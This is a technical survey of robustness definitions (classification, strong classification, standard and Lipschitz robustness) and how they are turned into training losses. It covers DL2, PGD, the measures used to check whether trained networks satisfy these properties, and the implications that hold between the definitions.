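# Which robustness constraints can be encoded in neural network training, and whether trained networks obey them

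## Robustness as a constraint on training

Constraint-driven training, or property-driven training, trains a neural network to obey a rule stated in logic. A translation turns the rule into a number that measures how far the network is from obeying it, and training reduces that number together with the ordinary error on the data. The most common such rule is robustness, which requires that a small change to an input not change the network's output much. Robustness has several formal definitions, and some are harder than others to turn into a number that training can use.

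In *Property-driven Training* (2021), Casadio, Daggitt and colleagues compared four definitions of robustness to see which can be encoded in training. They matched each to an existing approach to training and argued that the simplest, "the predicted class does not change", cannot be encoded directly. The revised version, *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, appeared in 2022 at CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification. It renamed one of the definitions and narrowed the claim to a single framework, *DL2* (Fischer, Balunović and colleagues, 2019), which translates logical constraints into loss functions.

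### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function f that takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns one score for each class. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels and ten classes, so a classifier for it takes 784 numbers and returns ten. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, called the argmax of the scores. Many networks end in a softmax layer, which rescales the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The scores can be read as probabilities only after this rescaling.

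The network's weights determine what f computes, and training searches for good weights. A loss function L measures the error on an input whose correct label is y. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which equals −log f_c(x) for an input x of true class c, where f_c(x) is the probability the network gives to class c. The loss is 0 at probability 1 and about 0.16 at probability 0.85, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on successive batches of examples. Where the loss is flat, the weights don't change because there is no slope to follow.

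A network can have a very low loss on its data and still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies them. In an example from MIT lecture notes, a network classifies a photograph of a pig as an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for people to see. Networks are normally vulnerable in this way unless they have been trained against it. In one experiment by Fischer and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST classifier reached 99.56% accuracy, yet an attack found a violation of their robustness constraint in the neighborhood of every image.

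### Four definitions

All four definitions have the form "for all x, if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then ...", where x̂ is a data point with true class c and ε is a tolerance. They differ in what comes after "then". The inputs within distance ε of x̂ form the ε-ball around it. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the ball is a cube, and each pixel may change by up to ε independently of the others.

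| Definition | What must hold for every x in the ε-ball | Reading | Training tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness, CR(ε) | argmax f(x) = c | Every nearby input gets the correct class | Data augmentation |
| Strong classification robustness, SCR(ε, η) | f_c(x) ≥ η | Every nearby input gives the true class a score of at least η | Logical constraints |
| Standard robustness, SR(ε, δ) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ | The output moves by at most δ | Adversarial training |
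| Lipschitz robustness, LR(ε, L) | ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ | The output moves by at most L times as far as the input moved | Lipschitz training |

The name SCR dates from 2022; the 2021 version uses the term "approximate classification robustness" for the same formula. Some of the definitions imply others, as LR implies SR with δ = εL, but the four can't all be ranked from strongest to weakest.

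The last column of the table gives Casadio and colleagues' interpretation of existing practice. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images to the data set, for example copies with random noise, and gives each copy the label of the original. They match it with CR because a network that fits such data perfectly gives the correct class to every copy. The weakness of this method is that a copied label can be wrong. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter in the tutorial for Vehicle (a language for writing specifications of neural networks), illustrates that the true boundary between two classes may run through the ε-ball, in which case some of the copies are mislabelled.

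Training with logical constraints can in principle use any formula. It is linked to SCR because Fischer and colleagues chose a lower bound on the score of the true class as their robustness constraint. Casadio and colleagues report this bound as η = 0.52. Lipschitz training limits how steeply the network's function can change. One method projects the network's weight matrices onto those with a suitable Lipschitz constant, and another solves a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem.

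The link between adversarial training and SR is the most debatable of the four. Adversarial training minimises the largest loss anywhere in the ε-ball around x̂, rather than the loss at x̂ itself. Casadio and colleagues link it to SR because training cannot be expected to drive the loss of every perturbed input to zero, so some deviation δ must be acceptable, and SR bounds deviation. Most descriptions, however, present adversarial training as a way of getting classes right, which fits CR more naturally. The lecture notes *Introduction to Adversarial Examples* (2019) define the underlying task as minimising the expected 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as better prediction accuracy on perturbed inputs.

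Their argument depends on how one measures deviation. The 2021 paper first writes SR with the label in place of the network's own output, ‖f(x) − y‖ ≤ δ, and uses the training loss as the distance. If that loss is cross-entropy and the scores are probabilities, the condition is −log f_c(x) ≤ δ, or equivalently f_c(x) ≥ e^(−δ). This is SCR with η = e^(−δ), and a δ of about 0.65 corresponds to η = 0.52. The same training method can therefore count as training for SR or for SCR, depending on the distance used. The paper later recommends comparing f(x) with f(x̂), as in the table, because comparing with the label would penalize a network that is steady but wrong around x̂ for its error rather than for a lack of robustness.

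### The combined objective and one training step

Constraint-driven training minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = α · L + β · L_C

L is the prediction loss, and L_C is the constraint loss, the extra term obtained by translating the formula. The weights α and β set the relative importance of accuracy and satisfying the constraint. Casadio and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0.2 in their experiments; Flinkow and colleagues write the weights as λ and 1 − λ. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, describe a textbook form of the method that uses the constraint loss alone. This is not enough for robustness, because a network that returns the same scores for every input satisfies SR and LR perfectly but is useless as a classifier. Fischer and colleagues therefore added a cross-entropy term in all their training experiments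 with labelled images.

A small example shows how a formula becomes a loss. Suppose the rule is that the network's output at 0 must exceed 2. As a statement this is either true or false, and a graph of its truth value against f(0) is a step with no slope on either side. The difference 2 − f(0) carries the same information in its sign (positive when the rule fails, negative when it holds) and has a slope everywhere. The example is Vehicle's, although the tutorial prints the subtraction the other way round, which would push the output in the wrong direction. Fischer and colleagues also cut the number off at zero, so that a network pays nothing once it satisfies the rule. Their translation of "a ≤ b" is max(a − b, 0). Applied to SR, as Flinkow and colleagues show, it gives

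L_C = max(0, ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ − δ)

and applied to SCR it gives max(0, η − f_c(x)).

Both expressions apply to a single input x, whereas the definitions cover every x in the ball. Training therefore searches the ball for the worst x it can find. A single training step works as follows.

1. Take a training image x̂ with its label and hold the weights fixed.
2. Search the ε-ball for an input x′ that violates the constraint badly. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the slope of the constraint loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small amount in the direction that makes the violation worse, and repeats. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania explain why the plain gradient step is not enough: nothing in it keeps the altered image within the permitted distance. After each move PGD therefore projects the image back into the ball, which for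 a cube means clipping each pixel to the range from x̂ − ε to x̂ + ε.
3. Compute the constraint loss at x′ and the prediction loss at x̂, and add them with their weights.
4. Now hold x′ fixed, compute the slope of the total with respect to the network's weights, and move the weights downhill.

Suppose the image is a 7, and the network gives class 7 a probability of 0.85 at x̂ and 0.60 at the x′ that PGD has found. We measure the distance between outputs as the largest change in any score, and assume that this is the change of 0.25 on class 7. If δ is 0.05, the constraint loss is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. The prediction loss is −log 0.85, or about 0.16, so with α = 1 and β = 0.2 the total loss is about 0.20. The update raises the probability of 7 at x̂ and brings the two outputs closer together. The weights will have changed by the next time training uses this image, so PGD searches again and may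 find a different x′.

Implementations differ in how they search. Fischer and colleagues use PGD to minimise the loss of the negated constraint, which still has a slope where the constraint holds and the constraint's own loss is flat. Adversarial training is a special case of the same scheme in which β is 0 and the prediction loss is evaluated at the worst input that PGD finds.

### Measuring whether a network obeys

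Casadio and colleagues found the existing terminology confused and proposed three measures of how close a trained network is to satisfying the property. Each measure is an average over the points of a data set.

- **Constraint satisfaction (CSat)** is the share of data points around which the property holds for every input in the ball. Establishing this takes a verifier, a program such as Marabou that tries to prove a property for a whole region at once.
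- **Constraint security (CSec)** is the share of data points around which an attack, normally PGD, fails to find a violation.
- **Constraint accuracy (CAcc)** takes a number of random inputs from the ball around each data point and gives the share of them that satisfy the property.

CSat is the only one of the three that gives a guarantee. It can never exceed CSec, because no attack can succeed around a point where the property holds. It also takes a lot of computation and tends to be low. Vehicle's tutorial describes trying to verify a small ordinary classifier on 500 images from Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. The verifier proved robustness for 413 of the images at the smallest ε, and for 149, 19 and none at three successively larger values. Casadio and colleagues left CSat out of their 2021 experiments and noted from preliminary runs with Marabou that a high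 score is very hard to reach by training.

CAcc errs in the other direction. In their study it was 100% for SR and above 98% for SCR, so high that they did not discuss it further. CAcc can be far higher than CSec. Flinkow and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier without constraints and tested it for SR with ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. It satisfied the property on 85.64% of random samples but on only 0.49% of the inputs that PGD found.

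A rough calculation explains the gap. If a score depends linearly on the 784 pixels, with weights of equal magnitude w, an attacker who moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by 784 · w · ε. Uniform random noise moves some pixels in the harmful direction and others in the opposite one, so most of the effect cancels, and the standard deviation of the shift is only about 16 · w · ε. The attacker's shift is about 48 times as large, and no feasible number of random samples will come near it. Real networks are not linear, but over a small ball they are often close enough for the comparison to hold. CAcc is therefore a fair estimate of how often random noise violates the property, but it is a poor guide to whether the property holds.

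The constraint accuracy that Fischer and colleagues report is CSec in this terminology, because they measure it with an attack. Each measure also requires a property as well as a search method, and a network trained for SCR can give quite different results when scored for SR. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) avoids this mismatch by using the same formula for training and verification.

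### Three senses of "cannot be encoded"

Saying that a property cannot be encoded in training can mean at least three things, and an argument for one is not an argument for the others.

A formula may have a clear truth value but no useful gradient for training. For example, the predicted class stays constant as the scores shift and changes only when one score overtakes another, so a loss that checks only the class is flat almost everywhere. The problem may be how the formula is written. If an output must exceed 2, the difference between the output and 2 provides a slope that the truth value lacks.

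Each method accepts only formulas of a certain form. DL2 accepts comparisons between quantities that are differentiable almost everywhere, joined by "and", "or" and "not". This is broader than what some earlier methods accept. Fischer and colleagues point out that a method by Hu and others handles only rules that are linear in the network's output, so it cannot express the Lipschitz condition. Some methods also restrict the region of inputs. The framework of Flinkow and colleagues requires constant lower and upper bounds in each dimension, so they had to simplify some properties of a drone controller in which the bounds on one coordinate depended on the value of another. These limits are specific to the method, and a different method may not have them.

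**A low loss may not imply the property.** Even when the formula translates into a loss with a gradient, minimising that loss does not establish that the network satisfies the specification. Ideally, a loss would be both sound and complete, terms that Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) borrow from logic in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*. A loss is sound if a low value guarantees that the network satisfies the specification, and complete if a network that satisfies the specification always has a low loss. DL2 has a theorem of this kind, which states that the loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds. Capucci and colleagues object that the loss is never exactly zero in practice, and that the theorem does not establish what a small positive value means. An average SR loss of 0.001 could come from a network that overshoots δ by 0.001 around every image, or from one that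 stays within δ around 999 images in a thousand and overshoots by 1 around the last.

The "for all" adds a second gap of the same kind. A loss of zero at the input that PGD found shows that the constraint holds at that input, but not throughout the rest of the ball. Capucci and colleagues' theory does not yet cover "for all" over a continuous space, such as the set of possible perturbations of an image. Flinkow and colleagues concede that loss-based methods provide almost no formal guarantees.

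The claim about CR depends on which of these meanings is used. In 2021, Casadio and colleagues gave the reason that argmax is not differentiable, which is an objection of the first kind. The 2022 wording limits the claim to the DL2 framework, which moves it towards the second kind by making it about one method. However, the DL2 paper includes a query language for finding inputs to a trained network that fit a given description, and in that language "the class is y" means that every other class has a lower probability than y. These comparisons are differentiable, and DL2 can translate them. Rewriting the formula this way does not show whether a network trained on it would keep its class throughout the ε-ball, which is a question of the third kind.

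## How the definitions of robustness differ in strength and meaning

A network that satisfies one definition of robustness is certain to satisfy another only if the first implies the second. The table lists the implications that hold at a data point x̂ with true class c when the distance between two outputs is measured by the largest difference in any class's score.

| If a network satisfies | it also satisfies | provided that |
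|---|---|---|
| LR(ε, L) | SR(ε, εL) | (no condition) |
| SCR(ε, η) | CR(ε) | the scores are probabilities and η is above ½ |
| SCR(ε, η) | SR(ε, 1 − η) | the scores are probabilities |
| SR(ε, δ) | CR(ε) | the true class leads every other class by more than 2δ at x̂ |

None of these implications holds in reverse. Casadio and colleagues give the first two and conclude that SR and LR can't be ranked against CR and SCR. This is true for arbitrary values of δ, η and L, but the last two rows give implications between the two groups for suitable values.

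### Lipschitz robustness and standard robustness

Suppose f satisfies LR(ε, L) at x̂, and take any x in the ε-ball. Then

‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ L‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lε

The first inequality is LR, and the second holds because x is within ε of x̂. The output therefore changes by at most εL, as SR(ε, εL) requires.

SR does not imply LR, because SR limits how far the output moves but not how quickly. For example, a network with one input x and one output can output 0 for negative x, kx for positive x until this reaches δ, and δ from then on. Two ReLU units, which compute max(0, z) and are among the most common components of neural networks, are enough to build it. If x̂ is 0, the output never moves by more than δ, so SR(ε, δ) holds for every k, but LR(ε, L) fails whenever k is greater than L.

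The two versions of the paper make different claims. In 2021, Casadio and colleagues wrote that there is no L for which SR(ε, δ) implies LR(ε, L), and the example proves this. The 2022 version says that some SR models are not LR for any L, which is false for ReLU networks. In the example, k is fixed, so L = k works. More generally, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use the fact that a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by at most the product of its layers' individual stretch factors. Each factor is finite, and a ReLU layer's is 1, so the product is a finite L. The 2022 argument is that the Lipschitz inequality can always be broken by shrinking the input distance enough, but in a ReLU network the output distance shrinks too. A model with no L has to jump at x̂ or be infinitely steep there, like the square root of |x| at 0.

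Therefore, ε and δ alone do not imply any particular L. Every ReLU network is Lipschitz robust for some L, so describing a network as Lipschitz robust is informative only if the value of L is given.

LR at a single point is also weaker than its name suggests, because it compares perturbed inputs only with x̂, not with each other. Wurm (2024), in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, gives the example of a function that equals x when x is rational and 0 when x is irrational. It satisfies LR with L = 1 at the point 0 but is discontinuous at every other point. If LR holds at every point of the input space with the same L, the function is Lipschitz continuous in the usual sense, and ε no longer matters.

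### Score thresholds and the predicted class

SCR implies CR when η is above ½, because the other classes then share less than ½ of the probability and none can have a higher probability than the true class. At η = ½ a tie is possible, but only with two classes, because softmax gives every class a positive probability. Below ½ the implication fails. With η = 0.4, for example, a network may give the true class 0.40 and another class 0.45, which satisfies SCR but misclassifies the input.

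The argument also fails if the scores are not probabilities. Casadio and colleagues assumed a softmax layer in their analysis, but in their 2021 experiments they limited each score to between −100 and 100 instead, because Marabou could not handle softmax. They kept η = 0.52. Such a network can give the true class a score of 0.52 and another class 90, so the SCR constraint in those experiments did not imply CR.

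CR does not imply SCR either. If a network gives the true class 0.19 and each of nine other classes 0.09, it predicts the right class, but 0.19 is far below the SCR threshold of η = 0.52.

If the network's outputs are probabilities, SCR also limits how far they can move. The true class's probability stays between η and 1 throughout the ball, and every other class's probability stays between 0 and 1 − η, so no probability can change by more than 1 − η. SCR with η = 0.95 therefore implies SR with δ = 0.05. For η = 0.52, the implied δ is 0.48, which is too loose to be of much use.

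### Two images on which the definitions disagree

Casadio and colleagues illustrate the difference between SR and CR with two hypothetical MNIST images. A network gives the first an 85% probability of being a 7 and the second, which is ambiguous, 51%. Each image is then perturbed slightly, with two possible outcomes. The table adds verdicts for δ = 0.05 and η = 0.52, assuming that 9 is the only serious rival to 7. Each verdict is based only on the original image and the one perturbed image.

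| Probability of 7 | Predicted class | SR | CR | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% → 83% | stays 7 | holds | holds | holds |
| 85% → 45% | changes to 9 | fails | fails | fails |
| 51% → 91% | stays 7 | fails | holds | fails |
| 51% → 49% | changes to 9 | holds | fails | fails |

SR and CR give the same result for the clear image but different results for the ambiguous one. Casadio and colleagues think CR gives the wrong result in both of the last two rows. In their view, a little noise should not turn a doubtful 7 into a near-certain one, and there is little wrong with a network that moves from 51% to 49%. SCR is violated in both rows regardless of the perturbation, because the original image is in its own ball and its 51% is already below the threshold.

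Their conclusion that the definitions agree on images with high confidence is only partly true. If the network's probability for 7 on the clear image falls from 85% to 70%, SR with δ = 0.05 fails although the class is still 7. High confidence does rule out the opposite case, in which SR holds and the class changes. Under SR the leading class can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so a lead of more than 2δ cannot disappear. The clear image has a lead of 70 percentage points, so any δ below 0.35 protects its class. The ambiguous image has a lead of 2 points, so δ would have to be below 0.01 to protect its class.

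Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove the corresponding result for LR. If no score can change by more than L times the input distance, then no score changes by more than Lε within the ball, so the predicted class stays the same if its score leads every other by more than 2Lε. Without such a lead, a Lipschitz bound does not guarantee that the class stays the same.

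*RoMA* (2021) proposes a compromise that counts a change of label as a violation only if the new label's score is above a high threshold. With a threshold of 52%, the change from 51% to 49% would not count, because the new label, 9, has only 51%. The fall from 85% to 45% would count, because 9 has 55%. With a threshold of 60%, neither would count, so this definition also depends on the choice of a number.

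### When the class should change inside the ball

Suppose a data set contains a 7 and a 9 that are less than 2ε apart. An image halfway between them lies in the ε-balls around both, so CR requires the network to classify it as both a 7 and a 9, which is impossible. SCR is also impossible to satisfy when the scores are probabilities and η is above ½, because the two probabilities would have to add up to more than 1. Leino and colleagues state in a lemma that if a classifier keeps its class throughout the ε-balls around a set of points, any two of those points with different predicted classes are more than 2ε apart.

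SR can be satisfied in an ambiguous region like this one, but only if the network is unsure on both sides of it. The outputs for the two images can each differ from the output for the shared image by at most δ, so they can differ from each other by at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, a network that treats the two images evenly can give 7 a probability of at most 0.55 on the first image and 9 a probability of at most 0.55 on the second. Its prediction loss on each is then at least about 0.60, compared with 0.16 at a probability of 0.85.

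Overlaps of this kind are rare in the standard image collections. Yang and colleagues measured the distance from every training image to the nearest one with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. In MNIST, the smallest distance was 0.737, so the balls don't overlap at the usual ε of 0.1 or even at 0.3. In CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the smallest distance was 0.212, and the usual ε is 0.031. SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, contained one image twice with different labels, and CR can't hold at both copies for any ε. Without these copies and one very noisy image, out of 73,257 images, the smallest distance was 0.094, still more than twice the usual ε.

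Yang and colleagues also prove that if classes are this far apart, some classifier is both accurate and robust on them. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows that a two-layer network of a special type is enough, with one hidden unit for each data point. Such a network in effect looks up the nearest training image. These results show that CR is consistent on the data, but they don't show that ordinary training will find a good solution. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that an ε of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, the same 0.031, is too large for some CIFAR-10 images, which reduces accuracy, and smaller than necessary for others. It proposes a separate radius for each image. *Robust Alignment* (2026) similarly perturbs images near the network's decision boundary less strongly, on the grounds that this improves accuracy on clean images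 and hardly affects robustness.

Even where no balls overlap, a true boundary may cross one of them, and CR then requires the wrong answer on the far side. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, separate several requirements that are easy to confuse:

- every perturbed input must get the true class of the original, as in CR;
- every perturbed input must get its own true class, which may differ from the original's;
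- only perturbed inputs whose true class has not changed must get that class.

Each of the first two definitions implies the third, and all three coincide if no perturbation in the ball changes the true class. The second is the best description of a correct classifier, but it can't normally be evaluated during training because the perturbed inputs have no labels. CR needs only the label of the original image, but it assumes that the data points lie at least ε from any true class boundary. Casadio and colleagues accept that this is usually reasonable, since most data sets give each image a single label.

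Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, prove that for some data distributions with cleanly separated classes, if the radius ε is only slightly too large, the classifier that is optimal for robustness disagrees with the most accurate one on half of all inputs. These distributions are constructed, so the result does not estimate the effect on real images. The paper suggests giving each data point a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest data point of another class. Balls of this size around points of different classes do not overlap, although the true class boundary may still cross a ball if the data set has no examples from the other side.

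### Requiring an unchanged class everywhere

The definitions so far apply only around the data points. A user might want robustness everywhere, since the network will receive inputs outside the data set. For inputs without a label, CR has to mean that the network predicts the same class for x and every input within ε of x.

This rules out almost every useful classifier. We can change an image of a 7 into an image of a 9 in steps no larger than ε. If the predicted class can't change in any one step, the network must give both images the same class. The same argument applies to any other pair of images. Casadio and colleagues therefore list CR and SCR as undesirable as global properties.

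The only way to avoid this problem is to allow ties. Wurm describes a function whose two class scores are equal throughout an interval of width 1. One class scores higher to the left of the interval, and the other scores higher to the right. Inside the interval, either class counts as a correct prediction, so a ball with a radius of up to ½ never contains inputs from both sides. In general, the tied strip has to be 2ε wide for balls of radius ε. Wurm gives the width as ε, but a ball centered in such a strip would reach past both edges. He notes that ordinary training does not produce networks with such regions.

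Leino and colleagues create the strip deliberately by giving their classifier an additional output that means "no prediction". Their global definition requires only that two inputs within ε of each other never get different real classes. A network could satisfy this by always abstaining, so they train it to abstain as rarely as possible on the data. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) keeps the original classes and applies the requirement only to inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence. It then computes the smallest confidence threshold for which the requirement holds.

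SR and LR need no such exceptions, because scores can change gradually from one class to the other. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, had already argued for limiting the change in scores because a definition based on labels needs a different radius for each point. A point deep inside a class should tolerate much larger perturbations than one near a boundary.

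### Constant networks and the true label

SR and LR don't exclude a constant network, which satisfies SR with δ = 0 and LR with L = 0, because neither definition depends on the correct class. Balcan and colleagues make the same criticism of certificates that guarantee only an unchanged prediction. CR excludes a constant network for most of the data. With ten equally common classes, for example, such a network can satisfy CR at only one data point in ten.

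The prediction loss is therefore all that keeps training for SR or LR away from the constant solution. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a prediction loss of 2.30 and a constraint loss of zero. A fragile network that gives the true class 0.85 on every clean image has a prediction loss of 0.16, and with δ = 0.05 its SR loss can't exceed 0.95, since probabilities can't move by more than 1. With the weights α = 1 and β = 0.2, the fragile network's total loss is at most 0.35, compared with 2.30 for the constant network. β would have to exceed about 2.25 for the constant network to have a lower total loss than even the most fragile such network.

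Accuracy and robustness are no longer separate if the constraint compares the output with the true label. Suppose a network gives an image of a 7 a probability of 0.10 for class 7 and keeps that probability throughout the ball. Its SR loss is zero because SR compares the output with the network's own output at x̂. If the constraint uses the label instead, the probability is off by 0.90, and the loss is 0.85 with δ = 0.05. Casadio and colleagues object that α and β then no longer have their intended meanings, because raising β increases the pressure for accuracy as well as for robustness.

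The label version of SR becomes SCR when cross-entropy is the distance, and it also does so for probabilities when the distance is the largest change in any score. The threshold is then η = 1 − δ, because a label has 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Using labels affects LR more severely, because the permitted distance L‖x − x̂‖ is zero at x = x̂. The network would have to reproduce the label exactly there, but a softmax layer never gives a probability of exactly 1. Comparing f(x) with f(x̂), as the 2022 definitions do, removes both problems. The paper argues that SCR can't be changed in the same way, because finding the network's own predicted class requires the argmax that SCR is meant to avoid.

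*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the sum of two parts. The natural error covers cases where the network is wrong at x̂, and the boundary error covers cases where it is right at x̂ but wrong somewhere else in the ball. The network fails CR in both cases. In the paper's training method, TRADES, the adversarial part of the loss uses the classifier's own scores in place of the true labels, following the same principle as the 2022 version of SR.

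### Interpreting δ, η and L

CR is the easiest definition to explain because its only parameter is ε. SR and SCR each add a parameter for the output, δ and η respectively. Values such as δ = 0.05 and η = 0.52 have a clear meaning for probabilities but not much for raw scores. For example, dividing all of a network's raw scores by 100 lets it satisfy SR with a δ one hundredth as large, but every predicted class stays the same and the network's decisions are no more robust.

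Even with a fixed scale, it can be hard to justify a particular δ. Katz and colleagues checked a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, at five arbitrary inputs with the same input radius of 0.018. Three of the inputs were robust when the scores had to change by less than 0.01, four when the limit was 0.02, and all five when it was 0.03. The network was the same each time, so readers need to know why a limit was chosen in order to interpret the result.

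L is the hardest to interpret, because it relates two distances that have no natural common unit. Casadio and colleagues ask what it would mean for the output probabilities to move no more than twice as far as the image. L also depends on the units, so the same network has an L 255 times smaller if pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Multiplying L by ε gives a more familiar quantity, the largest change in the output that LR permits anywhere in the ball, which is the δ of SR. Unlike SR, LR sets a tighter limit close to x̂, so at a tenth of the radius it permits a tenth of the change.

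### Scores or decisions

Casadio and colleagues advise against using CR and SCR when there is an alternative. In principle, they prefer LR because it limits changes in the output most strongly and makes sense over the whole input space, although it is the least interpretable definition. Experiments are needed to determine whether training with LR also gives the most robust networks.

However, users usually care about the decision and not the score. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines robustness in terms of the decision, which small perturbations must leave unchanged. A car that reads a speed-limit sign acts on the class it predicts. If noise moves the probability of the correct sign from 51% to 49%, the car may drive at the wrong speed, even though SR with δ = 0.05 holds. A rise from 51% to 91% does not change what the car does. For this user, the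 CR verdicts that Casadio and colleagues treat as errors are correct.

CR is unsuitable for a system that uses the network's confidence as well as its predicted class. If a hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 90% to a doctor, an unwarranted rise from 51% to 91% leaves a doubtful scan unchecked, and CR does not detect the change. The case against CR is therefore strongest where confidence matters or many inputs are ambiguous, and weaker for the standard image datasets, in which differently labelled images are far apart.

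A user who cares only about decisions can still train for SR or LR and then check that the correct class leads by more than 2δ (for SR) or 2Lε (for LR) at each data point. Where the lead is smaller, SR and LR do not guarantee that the decision will stay the same under perturbation.

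## Why an unchanged predicted class needs a substitute constraint

A user who cares only about decisions wants CR. The most direct way to train for it is to penalise the network whenever it predicts the wrong class somewhere in the ε-ball. Casadio and colleagues rule this out for DL2 because argmax is not differentiable, and they treat SCR as the substitute. Their objection holds for any loss that uses argmax itself, but we can express the same property by comparing scores, which gives a loss with a useful gradient. This leaves a smaller problem with ties, and the separate question of whether a lower loss means fewer violations.

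### Why argmax gives training no direction

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an input of class 1 the probabilities (0.40, 0.45, 0.15). Argmax returns class 2, so a loss that counts errors is 1. A small update to the weights changes the probabilities to (0.42, 0.43, 0.15). The network is now closer to the right answer, but argmax still returns class 2 and the loss is still 1. Another update of the same size gives (0.44, 0.41, 0.15), and the loss drops to 0. The loss is constant until the two classes tie, so before that point it doesn't show which updates bring the network closer to the right answer.

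Argmax divides the possible scores into one region per class. Inside a region it is constant, so its gradient is zero. On the border between two regions, where scores tie, it jumps and has no gradient. A loss that depends on the scores only through argmax therefore also has zero gradient inside a region, with respect to both the weights and the pixels. During training, PGD has no gradient to follow and stays where it started, and the update leaves the weights unchanged. Averaging the loss over 60,000 examples doesn't help, because each example's gradient is zero.

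Argmax is a problem for training because its derivative is zero away from ties. "Not differentiable" describes this only loosely, since the function max(a − b, 0), on which DL2 relies, is not differentiable at a = b either. That does little harm because training rarely lands exactly on that point and the slope on one side of it is informative. Fischer and colleagues require only that the quantities in a constraint be differentiable almost everywhere, and argmax meets this requirement. If we number the classes, DL2's rule for equality turns "argmax f(x) = 1" into the loss |argmax f(x) − 1|. This loss is zero exactly when the constraint holds, as DL2's theorem requires, and it is differentiable almost everywhere, but it is useless for training because its gradient is zero wherever it exists.

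The two properties that Fischer and colleagues claim for their losses therefore don't guarantee a useful gradient. They know the gradient matters, since they criticise an older system, Probabilistic Soft Logic, for losses whose gradient can be zero at a point that violates the constraint.

### How SCR avoids the problem

SCR constrains only the score of the true class, regardless of which class is predicted. Its loss is max(0, η − f_c(x)). For the probabilities (0.40, 0.45, 0.15), with class 1 as the true class and η = 0.52, the loss is 0.12. It falls steadily as the probability of class 1 rises, so gradient descent can reduce it from the start. Once that probability reaches 0.52, the loss is zero and class 1 must be the predicted class.

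The drawback is that SCR is stricter than CR. With the probabilities (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), the network correctly predicts class 1 with a lead of 15 percentage points, but the SCR loss is 0.07, so training will keep adjusting the network for an input it already classifies correctly. The difference between the constraints grows with the number of classes, because the leading class of a thousand may have a probability only slightly above 0.001. With two classes, the constraints are almost the same. The other class has probability 1 − f_c(x), so f_c(x) ≥ ½ holds exactly when the true class is at least as probable as the other.

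SCR also depends on the scores being probabilities, but some papers apply it to raw scores, before softmax. Fischer and colleagues illustrate their training method with a threshold on the true class's raw score, and *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* does the same, with a threshold of 0.7 for MNIST. Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores, so adding 100 to all ten of them changes no probability. A network can satisfy any ordinary threshold this way without making any decision more robust.

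The same paper acknowledges that a bound on one raw score is arbitrary and does not prevent the label from changing. It also calls CR the stronger property, whereas Casadio and colleagues ranked SCR as stronger for probabilities. For raw scores, neither property implies the other. With a threshold of 0.7 and true class 1, the raw scores (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) satisfy only CR, and (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) satisfy only SCR.

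### Rewriting CR as comparisons

A class has the highest score if no other class has a higher one. Apart from ties, CR therefore means that for every x in the ε-ball and every class j other than c,

f_c(x) ≥ f_j(x)

Each comparison involves two ordinary scores, and DL2's rule for "a ≤ b" gives it the loss max(f_j(x) − f_c(x), 0). With ten classes, DL2 adds up nine such terms. The table compares this pairwise loss with the SCR loss on the two outputs used above, with class 1 as the true class.

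| Probabilities | CR at this input | Pairwise loss | SCR loss (η = 0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) | holds | 0 | 0.07 |
| (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | fails | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In the first row, class 1 has a higher probability than both other classes, so both comparisons have a loss of zero. In the second row, only class 2 has a higher probability than class 1, which gives a loss of 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. Raising the probability of class 1 or lowering that of class 2 reduces this loss, so the loss acts on two scores, whereas the SCR loss acts on one.

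The contrast is less sharp inside a softmax network, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so none of them can change alone. In the second row, a descent step on the SCR loss changes the three raw scores in the proportions +0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, while a step on the pairwise loss changes them in the proportions +0.42, −0.43 and +0.01. The pairwise loss changes almost only the scores of the two competing classes, while the SCR loss also lowers the score of class 3, which is not close to becoming the predicted class.

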